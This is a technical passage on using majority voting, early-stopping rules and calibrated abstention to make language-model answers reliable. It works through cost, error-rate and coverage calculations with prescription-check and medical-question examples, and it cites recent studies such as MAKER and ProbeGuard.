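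Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions for nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

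The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, on the same scale as before. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 86–96% | 75–86% |
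| The same, plus a second model's activations | 89–98% | 81–93% |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the definition selects errors on which the samples agree. It can fall below 50% because samples of a correct answer sometimes vary, making the correct answer look less certain than the error. The other signals also got worse, which is more informative because they do not rely on disagreement.

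A second model helped because it often did not share the error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the high rates of shared errors reported earlier, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently.

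Users of commercial models usually can't see internal activations, but they can compare answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, take the average similarity among one model's samples and subtract the average similarity between those samples and other models' samples. This score is high when a model's samples agree with each other but not with those of the other models. In tests on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, among the 5% of answers on which a model's samples agreed most, the wrong answers had significantly higher scores than the right ones.

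Agreement between models does not prove that their answer is correct. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often 14 voters would all be wrong if each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, this happens about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their hidden scores, it happens about once in 66.

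### What to show besides the winner

A person acting on a vote needs enough information to judge how reliable it is. For a prescription check, the display might show: "Safe to dispense: 4 of 5 samples, all from one model with one prompt. In tests on similar prescriptions, 170 of 200 such votes were correct. The other sample flagged a possible interaction with warfarin."

The first sentence gives the source of the votes and the full count, which should include any unreadable samples. Naming the source keeps readers from mistaking five samples of one model for five separate opinions.

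A team replaces the margin formula with a test record by running the system on cases with known answers and recording how often each vote count is right. It should do this separately for each verdict, because "safe" and "dangerous" can differ greatly in reliability at the same margin. The number of test cases also matters, since 170 correct verdicts out of 200 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 89%.

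The display should show the objection because it may be right and serious. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping such a warning visible even when the system presents a single combined answer. They also recommend explaining how much disagreement to expect, because users may otherwise distrust a reliable answer. If 20 independent voters are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on 61% of questions, although the majority is almost never wrong. The researchers have not yet tested with users which form of display leads to better decisions.

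A unanimous vote needs the same test record, because it contains no dissent to signal a possible error. Even a perfect record can be too short for a high-stakes decision. For example, 60 unanimous answers without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%.

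## How many votes does a given reliability cost?

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how far the model's most likely answer leads the runner-up. On a yes/no question where 90% of samples give the same answer, it takes an average of 2.4 votes to identify that answer with 95% confidence, whether or not it is correct. If only 60% of samples give it, the average rises to 37.

### Tokens, delay and labels

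Providers charge by the token, so five samples cost up to five times as much as one. But the samples share a prompt, and providers charge less for reading it again. Anthropic normally charges 10% of the standard input price for a stored prompt, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. This discount doesn't apply to the replies, which usually make up most of the bill because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

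Five samples take about five times as long as one if they run in sequence, and as long as the slowest if they run in parallel. If one reply in ten takes more than a minute, at least one reply in a set of five will take that long 41% of the time. A system can avoid some of that wait by acting as soon as three of the five agree, since the remaining votes can't change the result. For work that can wait, such as an overnight audit, Anthropic halves its prices on batches of requests that it processes in its own time.

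Cases labelled with correct answers can cost far more than tokens. Suppose voting changes 5% of a model's single answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, a net gain of two percentage points. A team would need about 1,600 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance level. If an expert paid $100 an hour takes two minutes per case, the labels cost about $5,300.

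Small tests can easily mislead. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of voting on 80 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. On one benchmark, a full vote got 71 of the 80 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 94%. The paper's own method scored five points higher on the questions it answered, but the paper acknowledges that 80 questions were too few to establish the difference.

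### Five cheap votes or one better answer

Suppose each prescription check has a prompt of 3,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and a fifth of those prices for GPT-6 Sol. In the table, "cached" means that OpenAI charges its lower price for a stored prompt on every sample after the first.

| Option | Cost of 1,000 checks |
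|---|---|
| One Sol answer | $16 |
| Five Sol votes | $80 |
| Five Sol votes, cached | $58 |
| One Astra answer | $80 |
| Five Astra votes, cached | $292 |

Five Sol votes cost exactly as much as one Astra answer, and with caching the same money buys seven. According to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026), the smaller GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra, so the price of one Astra answer would buy 100 Luna votes. This comparison is for replies of equal length. If Sol wrote 2,000 tokens per reply instead of 1,000, $80 would buy only three uncached votes per check.

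The better option depends on accuracy as well as price. If Sol behaved like the model in the earlier prescription example, five votes would be right 84.4% of the time, and one Astra answer would be the better purchase if it were right more often than that. If Astra's accuracy were above 85%, no number of Sol votes could match it.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, drew at least 80 answers per problem from each open model they tested and used them to estimate its accuracy with one sample and with unlimited votes. The table shows these estimates for four of the models, in percent.

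| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, unlimited | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.0 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 62.6 |

On the science questions in GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B needs unlimited votes to match a single answer from the Qwen model, and Nemotron never gets close. On the competition mathematics in AIME, GPT-OSS-20B with voting scores four points higher than a single Qwen answer. That gap is little more than one problem, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. The better purchase can therefore depend on the task, even when the models and prices stay the same.

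### Stopping once the leader is safe

A fixed number of votes wastes samples on clear questions. The simplest fix is to stop when the remaining votes can't change the winner. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to votes among several models. In a yes/no vote of five, voting stops as soon as one answer has three votes. On the 1,000 prescriptions, where q is always 0.9 or 0.1, this takes 3.3 samples on average instead of five and always gives the same verdict as the full vote. Bahuguna's agreement gate also saved about a third of the samples, but it didn't guarantee the same verdict.

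Larger savings require accepting a small risk that the leader would have lost. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced the first widely used rule of this kind, Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, it considers only the leading answer, with v₁ votes, and the runner-up, with v₂:

1. Let θ be the leader's share of the samples that give one of these two answers. Before any votes, treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
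2. Update on the votes. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1.
3. Calculate the probability that θ is above one half.
4. Stop if this probability exceeds 95%, or after 40 samples.

Step 3 uses Atkinson and Romeijn's coin-toss calculation without their assumption that voters are right more often than wrong, so it gives only the probability that the model prefers the leading answer. That probability is 93.75% at 3–0 and 96.9% at 4–0, so four matching answers are enough to stop. With one dissenting answer, the rule stops at 6–1, and with two, at 8–2.

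Across 17 reasoning and coding benchmarks and three models of the time, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a vote with a fixed number of samples, and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. It used 10 samples per question with GPT-3.5-turbo and 21.7 with the weaker Vicuna-13B, out of a possible 40.

Komiyama and colleagues replaced the Beta rule with a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better the votes fit one hypothesis than another. Here the hypotheses are that the current leader is the model's most likely answer and that it isn't. If P is the estimated probability of the first and s is the number of different answers seen so far, the factor is approximately

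s · P / (1 − P)

The estimate of P uses all the answers and reserves a little probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. With the paper's settings, three matching answers give a factor of about 89, while a 2–1 split gives about 4. The system stops sampling when the factor passes a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold means more samples.

For GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH-500 benchmark, this rule needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed vote of ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote of 100. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the rule stops early mostly on easy problems, where replies are short. The Bayes factor matched or beat the Beta rule in all of the researchers' comparisons.

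### Using what past questions reveal

How many votes a question needs depends on how the model spreads its answers, and earlier questions offer a clue to that. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, show how to use it. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is known to give its preferred one with probability p, but nobody knows which one it prefers. The best rule is then to stop when one answer leads by

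k = ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up,

where δ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong one. For δ = 5%, the required lead is two votes at p = 0.9 and eight at p = 0.6. These leads give the averages of 2.4 and 37 samples at the start of this section. The average is so much higher at p = 0.6 because new votes cancel each other out almost as often as they extend the lead. In general, halving the gap between the two answers' probabilities roughly quadruples the number of samples.

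With more than two answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues proved that if the probabilities are known, it's enough to count votes for the leader, the runner-up and all other answers combined. This simpler rule needs no more samples than the exact one as the required confidence approaches 100%.

They also tested a realistic version that learned typical answer patterns from 70% of a benchmark's questions and then voted on the rest. On common-sense questions at 99% confidence, it used 6.2 samples with Qwen-2.5-72B, compared with 8.0 for Adaptive-Consistency. With Llama 3.1-405B, it used 9.1 compared with 12.0. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Qwen and fell by 0.7 points for Llama. The method has no advantage on a new kind of task, because there are no earlier questions to learn from.

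Their simulations also show that Adaptive-Consistency's threshold does not reliably predict its error rate. When the model gave its most common answer half the time and seven others less often, a 95% threshold selected the most common answer 99.5% of the time, using about 25 samples. A 70% threshold selected it only 50.4% of the time, because the rule assigns a probability of 75% to any answer with a single vote and so always stopped after one sample.

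Other recent rules collect more information from each sample. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities of the possible answers instead of just one answer per sample. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program, and can stop when the two methods agree.

### Why early stopping adds little accuracy

A stopping rule is designed to predict the winner of a larger vote, so it reproduces that vote's mistakes. Liu and colleagues showed this by running many rules on the same 16 stored samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B, and the table gives some of the results. The window rules stop when all the samples in a group of two or three agree. The Martingale Majority Certificate stops only when there is statistical proof that one answer has more than half of the model's probability.

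| Rule | GSM8K: samples | GSM8K: accuracy (%) | MATH: samples | MATH: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 81.2 | 1 | 48.8 |
| Window of two | 2.8 | 88.8 | 3.7 | 70.0 |
| Window of three | 4.3 | 88.8 | 6.0 | 73.8 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 15.8 | 88.8 | 15.8 | 73.8 |
| All 16 samples | 16 | 88.8 | 16 | 73.8 |

No rule that answered every question beat the full vote. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rule would have to leave some questions unanswered to do better, which is how their own method scored higher.

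That conclusion is slightly too strong, because stopping early can improve accuracy where more votes would reduce it. In the earlier example of scans, a vote of 51 is right 72.2% of the time. Stopping when one answer leads by three is right 75.8% of the time and takes 5.8 samples on average. Accuracy improves because a short vote sometimes returns the right answer by luck on the difficult scans. A fixed vote of seven is right 76.4% of the time, so the improvement doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

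By Liu and colleagues' formula, showing with 95% confidence that the model's most frequent answer leads by more than ten percentage points takes about 200 samples if the true lead is 80 points, 2,000 if it is 40 points and 22,000 if it is 20. *CITE* (2026) offers a guarantee that remains valid whenever the user decides to stop sampling, but it too concerns the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

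### A million steps without an error

Small error rates become serious when a task has many steps that all have to be right. A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and almost no chance of completing 1,000. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to overcome this in a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

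Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made each move a separate task:

1. Give the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
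2. Ask for the next move and the position that results from it.
3. Discard replies that are too long or in the wrong format, and draw new ones.
4. Keep sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes.
5. Pass the winning position to the next step.

For the success formula, assume the worst case, in which all errors on a step fall on one wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a sample is right. The margin formula from the previous section gives odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ that an answer with a lead of k is right. Since every vote ends with the same lead, every step is equally reliable, and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

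(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

| Required lead k | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a flawless run | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | almost 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 107 | almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k by one divides the expected number of errors by about 99, because the odds that a single sample is right are about 99 to 1. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 therefore raises the chance of success from 34% to 99% and takes a third more samples.

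The same property explains why long tasks need only slightly larger leads. To succeed with probability t, the required lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For large s, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99 and t = 95%, it is four votes for a million steps and five for 100 million. The total number of samples grows in proportion to s · ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

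The accuracy of a single sample matters much more. For a 95% chance of completing the million steps, a model that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of three votes, which takes about three samples per step. At 90% accuracy it needs a lead of eight votes, which takes ten samples, and at 60% it needs a lead of 42 votes, which takes about 210 samples.

Meyerson and colleagues used these formulas to choose a model before the run. They estimated each model's error rate on a random set of steps with known answers and projected the cost of the whole puzzle. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano had the cheapest tokens and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost. Its error rate was about one in a thousand, low enough for k = 3 to suffice. The full run completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

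### Why MAKER discarded some replies

The error rate of GPT-4.1 mini's replies rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once they exceeded about 700 tokens. In one example, the model misidentified which disks it could move, repeated itself about the rules and reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing its answer. Badly formatted replies often contained similar confusion. MAKER therefore limited replies to 750 tokens and rejected those in the wrong format instead of repairing them.

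Removing long replies barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare. The main benefit was that fewer steps had several wrong votes. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened on many more steps when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired the formatting, and discarding those replies reduced the number.

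These shared errors are dangerous because one bad step can make the whole task fail. Suppose a single step among the million has a q of 0.4. Voting until one answer leads by three would select the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four would lower that to 16%. With k = 3, the whole run could succeed at most 23% of the time, although the average error rate would barely change.

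Step 10,241 came close to this. It took 18 votes, and the correct answer won with at most ten of them. In samples of the two wrong answers, the model made the same mistake, reading the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and moving disk 13 there. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for one wrong move between two answers. The right answer needed a three-vote lead over each of them separately, not over their combined total.

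### What the result depends on

MAKER's steps were very small. Voting becomes impractical if each reply covers many steps, because the whole sequence has to be right. With p = 0.99, a reply that covers 1,000 steps is fully correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. Many real tasks don't divide into steps that small. A doctor's decision to refer a patient may depend on the whole record, and a smaller step that leaves out most of the record could omit the fact that matters.

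The prompt also told the model how to solve the puzzle. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of another disk, and otherwise make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. An ordinary program can follow this rule too. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan reliably, and voting on each step would make the model just as reliable at carrying out a bad plan.

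The evidence for independent errors is limited. Before the full run, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. But with about ten errors per test, this would happen 6% of the time even if every error had a one in four chance of recurring. The full run was a much larger test, and it revealed some unusually difficult steps. For tasks with more of these steps, the researchers suggest rewording the prompt between samples.

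The puzzle also has a known answer for every step, which made it easy to estimate p and choose k. A hospital would need experts to label examples of each kind of step, including the rare ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

In a first attempt to do without a supplied strategy, GPT-4.1 mini divided multiplication problems into smaller ones itself, using votes to choose how to divide each problem and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

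## When is declining to answer safer than voting?

Declining is safer than voting when a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer and some signal separates the likely errors from the rest. Disagreement among samples provides this signal when a model's answers to a question vary, but not when the model is consistently wrong. A system that declines only when the vote is split therefore still returns its systematic errors.

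### Coverage and selective risk

For a system that can abstain, *coverage* is the fraction of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 30 of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5%.

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers is hard to interpret without knowing what share of questions it answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all the questions asked, the first gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

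A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed. Most systems give each answer a confidence score, such as its vote share, and return the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and plotting the selective risk at every level of coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*. Risk falls steadily as the system declines more cases if the score is good, but the curve is flat if the score is unrelated to correctness, because the system then withholds the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones.

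### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on the loss from each outcome. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from a wrong answer, and c the loss from abstaining, such as a pharmacist's time or a patient's wait. A right answer has zero loss.

1. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L.
2. Abstaining costs c.
3. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when (1 − p)L ≤ c, which means

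p ≥ 1 − c/L

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Following it means taking the action with the lower expected harm in each case, so no other rule that uses the same p has a lower expected harm. If a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as abstaining, the system should answer only when p is at least 95%. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer always has a p of at least 50%, so abstaining is never the better choice if it is more than half as harmful as a wrong answer.

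L can be large even when a professional makes the final decision. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who saw incorrect suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, despite training in AI literacy. Those physicians would have done better with no suggestion.

When the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, the rule has two thresholds. Suppose missing a dangerous prescription causes a loss of M, a false alarm causes a loss of A, and abstaining causes a loss of c. Approving is better than abstaining when the probability of danger is below c/M, and blocking is better than abstaining when it is above 1 − c/A. With M = 100, A = 10 and c = 1, the system should approve below 1%, block above 90% and abstain in between. If a false alarm is no worse than abstaining, there is no reason to abstain,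 because blocking the prescription is at least as good.

### One rule, two sets of prescriptions

Chow's rule needs the value of p for the case at hand, but the same vote count can correspond to very different values of p. In the earlier set of 1,000 prescriptions, q is 0.9 on 850 and 0.1 on the 150 that mislead the model. Suppose that in a second set the model can only guess on the corresponding 150, so q is 0.5 for them. The table shows how coverage and accuracy on the answered cases change as the system declines more of the split votes.

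| Votes of five that the system accepts | q = 0.1 on the 150: coverage | q = 0.1: accuracy | q = 0.5 on the 150: coverage | q = 0.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every majority | 100% | 84.4% | 100% | 91.8% |
| 4–1 and 5–0 | 92% | 85.0% | 84% | 96.6% |
| 5–0 only | 59% | 85.0% | 51% | 99.1% |

In the second set, accepting only unanimous votes removes 78 of the 82 errors that voting would make, because the model's five samples rarely agree on the hard prescriptions. In the first set, the same rule withholds 410 answers and removes only 67 of 156 errors, compared with the 64 that withholding 410 answers at random would have removed.

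With a penalty of 1 for each abstention and 20 for each wrong answer, voting on everything gives a total penalty of 3,120 in the first set and 1,646 in the second. The unanimity rule reduces these totals to 2,181 and 583. Declining all 1,000 prescriptions gives a total of 1,000, so in the first set the best policy is not to use the system. Chow's rule gives the same result, because it requires an answer to be at least 95% likely to be right, and even unanimous votes in that set are right only 85% of the time.

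Requiring ten matching samples instead of five would cut the error rate among the answers to about 0.05% in the second set but leave it at 15% in the first.

Real models make both inconsistent and systematic errors. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions eight times, and the majority vote was right on 83.3% of them. On the 72% of questions where all eight samples agreed, the vote was right 91.5% of the time, so declining to answer the rest would have roughly halved the selective risk (the error rate on answered questions). The samples disagreed on 21 of the vote's 33 errors and were unanimous on the other 12.

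### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

A team can't read p off a vote, but it can choose a threshold by testing the system on cases with known answers. The difficulty is that a threshold may look safe on those cases by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with this by testing an upper limit on the risk instead of the observed risk:

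1. Choose a target risk α and an accepted chance δ of missing it, such as 5% each.
2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the labelled cases that the system would answer and the errors among them.
4. Find the error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ/K. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.
5. Use the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is no higher than α. If none qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

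Dividing δ by K matters because each extra threshold adds another chance of a lucky result. Five votes on a yes/no question allow only three thresholds, so K = 3. The table shows the method applied to 400 labelled prescriptions from the second set, with error counts close to those expected.

| Votes accepted | Answered | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 only | 205 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
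| 4–1 and 5–0 | 335 | 11 | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Every majority | 400 | 33 | 8.3% | 11.7% |

With a risk target of 5%, the system may answer only when the vote is unanimous. Accepting 4–1 votes as well has a true risk of 3.4%, which also meets the target, but 400 cases are too few to establish this. That rule would need about 1,000 cases to have an even chance of passing. In the first set of prescriptions, where every rule has a risk of about 15%, a threshold would almost never pass, however many cases were tested.

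Confirming that a system meets a strict error-rate target takes many labeled cases, even when the system makes no mistakes. For a single threshold and 95% confidence, a 1% target requires at least 299 answered cases without an error, and a 0.1% target requires at least 2,995.

The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and the system stays the same. Suppose a new drug comes into use and the model usually gets prescriptions for it wrong, so that q falls to 0.1 on 50 of the 850 easier prescriptions in the second set. Coverage would stay at 51%, so nothing would look unusual, but the risk among unanimous answers would rise from 0.9% to 6.7%. A change to the prompt or an update to the model by its provider would also void the guarantee.

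The guarantee also fails if the team chooses its candidate thresholds after seeing the results, or forgets to divide δ among them. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes both precautions, but their printed algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and uses the full δ each time. A team that copied the algorithm would not get the confidence level stated in the proof.

### Conformal abstention

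*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) was an influential early study of having a language model abstain when too few of its sampled answers agree. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues sampled several free-text answers from Google's Gemini Pro and had the model judge which ones matched. The system returned the answer with the most matches, or abstained if that number was below a threshold. They set the threshold using conformal prediction, which turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate, provided that new cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the threshold.

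Their rule is simple. With n labelled cases, a threshold qualifies if

(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen case as an error. With 99 labelled cases and a target of 5%, the system may make at most four errors on them. This guarantee is weaker than Dong and Shinnou's because it holds only on average over the labelled sets the team might have drawn, so any particular set may yield a threshold that misses the target.

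Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues don't count an abstention as an error, so their α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, not just those answered. In the first set of prescriptions, the unanimity rule gives 89 wrong answers per 1,000, which meets a 10% target even though 15% of the answers a user sees are wrong. A system could meet a 5% target by answering one question in ten and getting half of those wrong.

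In the experiments, the method kept errors within the target. It abstained much less often than methods based on the answer's probability on a dataset with long answers, and performed about as well as they did on short trivia answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't detect cases where the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

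A system needs a signal other than the votes to catch those cases. ProbeGuard, a method Wang, Wang and Yang propose for medical questions, tests a unanimous answer by presenting evidence against it. They built it on an existing system that draws eight answers from the open model Qwen3-8B. If the answers disagree, that system retrieves medical documents and asks the model again, for up to eight rounds.

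On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model's first eight answers were unanimous on 746 questions (59%), and the model was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79.0% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

Later agreement was even less reliable. Among MedQA questions that reached a consensus in the fourth round, 58.2% of the answers were wrong. The prompts for later rounds included the model's earlier answers and an instruction to reduce the uncertainty of its response, which pushed the model towards agreement whether or not the evidence had settled the question.

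The counter-evidence test applies only to first-round unanimity:

1. Ask the model for search queries that could support a different answer.
2. Retrieve documents with those queries.
3. Draw eight new answers with the documents in the prompt and an instruction to play devil's advocate, which allows a change of answer but does not demand one.
4. Record the share of new answers that keep the original choice.

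Across three sets of medical questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. The documents caused most of the changes on MedQA. The devil's-advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 majority answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

The test is a weak filter by itself, because at least 73% of the wrong answers passed it. Right answers also far outnumber wrong ones on MedQA, so a system that declined every case where the majority changed would withhold nearly as many right answers as wrong ones, or more. The rates imply that it would withhold at least 21 of the 646 right answers and at most 27 of the 100 wrong ones.

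ProbeGuard therefore combines the share of kept answers with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another. Among unanimous MedQA answers, a right answer got a higher combined score than a wrong one 68.5% of the time. The probability the model assigned to its own reply did almost as well, at 68.0%, and required no extra calls. Using all three signals raised the figure to 73.0%. But over all MedQA questions, including those with split votes, that probability was higher for a right answer than a wrong one only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

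The researchers then set a threshold on labelled questions, much as Dong and Shinnou do, with a target risk of 15%. On average over 50 random splits of the data, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Declining nearly half of the unanimous questions therefore lowered the error rate among unanimous answers only from 13.4% to 9.0%. With more labelled questions, the system could answer 89.2% at the 15% target, but only 21.9% at a 10% target.

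These are poor error rates for medical decisions. The study tested only three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1-8B changed up to 28.3% of its right answers, a much higher share than Qwen, so a larger model could also behave quite differently. The test is also slow. It took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers.

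Having a second model challenge the answers produced better results with stronger models. In another part of their experiment, Sedoc and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers as a short list of separate claims. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had to question the weakest claim at least once before accepting. The table divides the 142 questions on which all eight of Sonnet's samples agreed.

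| Haiku's verdict | Questions | Unanimous answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with no change of answer | 107 | 96.3% |
| Not accepted, or answer changed | 35 | 77.1% |

Declining the 35 contested questions would remove eight of the 12 unanimous errors, compared with about three if the system declined 35 at random. It would also withhold 27 right answers. Coverage would fall from 72% to 54%, and selective risk from 8.5% to 3.7%.

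Declining to give answers that a challenger model rejects helps only if the challenger is competent in the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right only 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for those it rejected, so a system that declined the rejected answers would have kept the less accurate group.

Asking the same model to check its own answer takes less compute, but how well it works depends even more on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared models' self-ratings with the average probability of the words in the answer, using five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

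| Model | School science: word probability | School science: self-check | Misconceptions: word probability | Misconceptions: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 88.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the largest gain on the science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, two of the other models did worse with a self-check than with word probabilities. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B fell from 61.4% to 49.4% and TinyLlama from 56.2% to 36.3%. A model that has learned a misconception may well mark it correct when checking its own answer, though TruthfulQA and the science questions differ in too many ways to prove that this is the cause.

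### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to decline by itself. In reinforcement learning, they can reward a right answer with +1, penalise a wrong one with −1 and give an abstention some reward r in between. A model that is right with probability p expects 2p − 1 from answering, so answering pays when

p > (1 + r)/2

This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of each outcome defined as how far its reward falls below the reward for a right answer. In theory, abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 produce thresholds of 75%, 50% and 25%, and coverage rises as the abstention reward falls.

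In practice, the reward gives developers little control over coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a method of this kind, called TruthRL, to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of factual questions. Across the three rewards, Qwen3-8B's coverage on trivia questions rose only slightly, from 76.7% to 78.1% and 79.1%. Llama 3.1-8B's coverage on questions about less familiar subjects fell when it should have risen, from 45.5% to 43.4% and 38.2%. A hospital that wanted fewer wrong answers from such a model could not rely on raising the reward for declining.

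The researchers compared trained abstention with an external threshold by adjusting the threshold until both methods had the same coverage. The table averages selective risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. R-Tuning and UCPO are two other ways to train a model to abstain. The last column shows results for a model trained only to answer accurately, with a threshold on the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

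| Trained abstention | Average coverage | Its selective risk | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, threshold on classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
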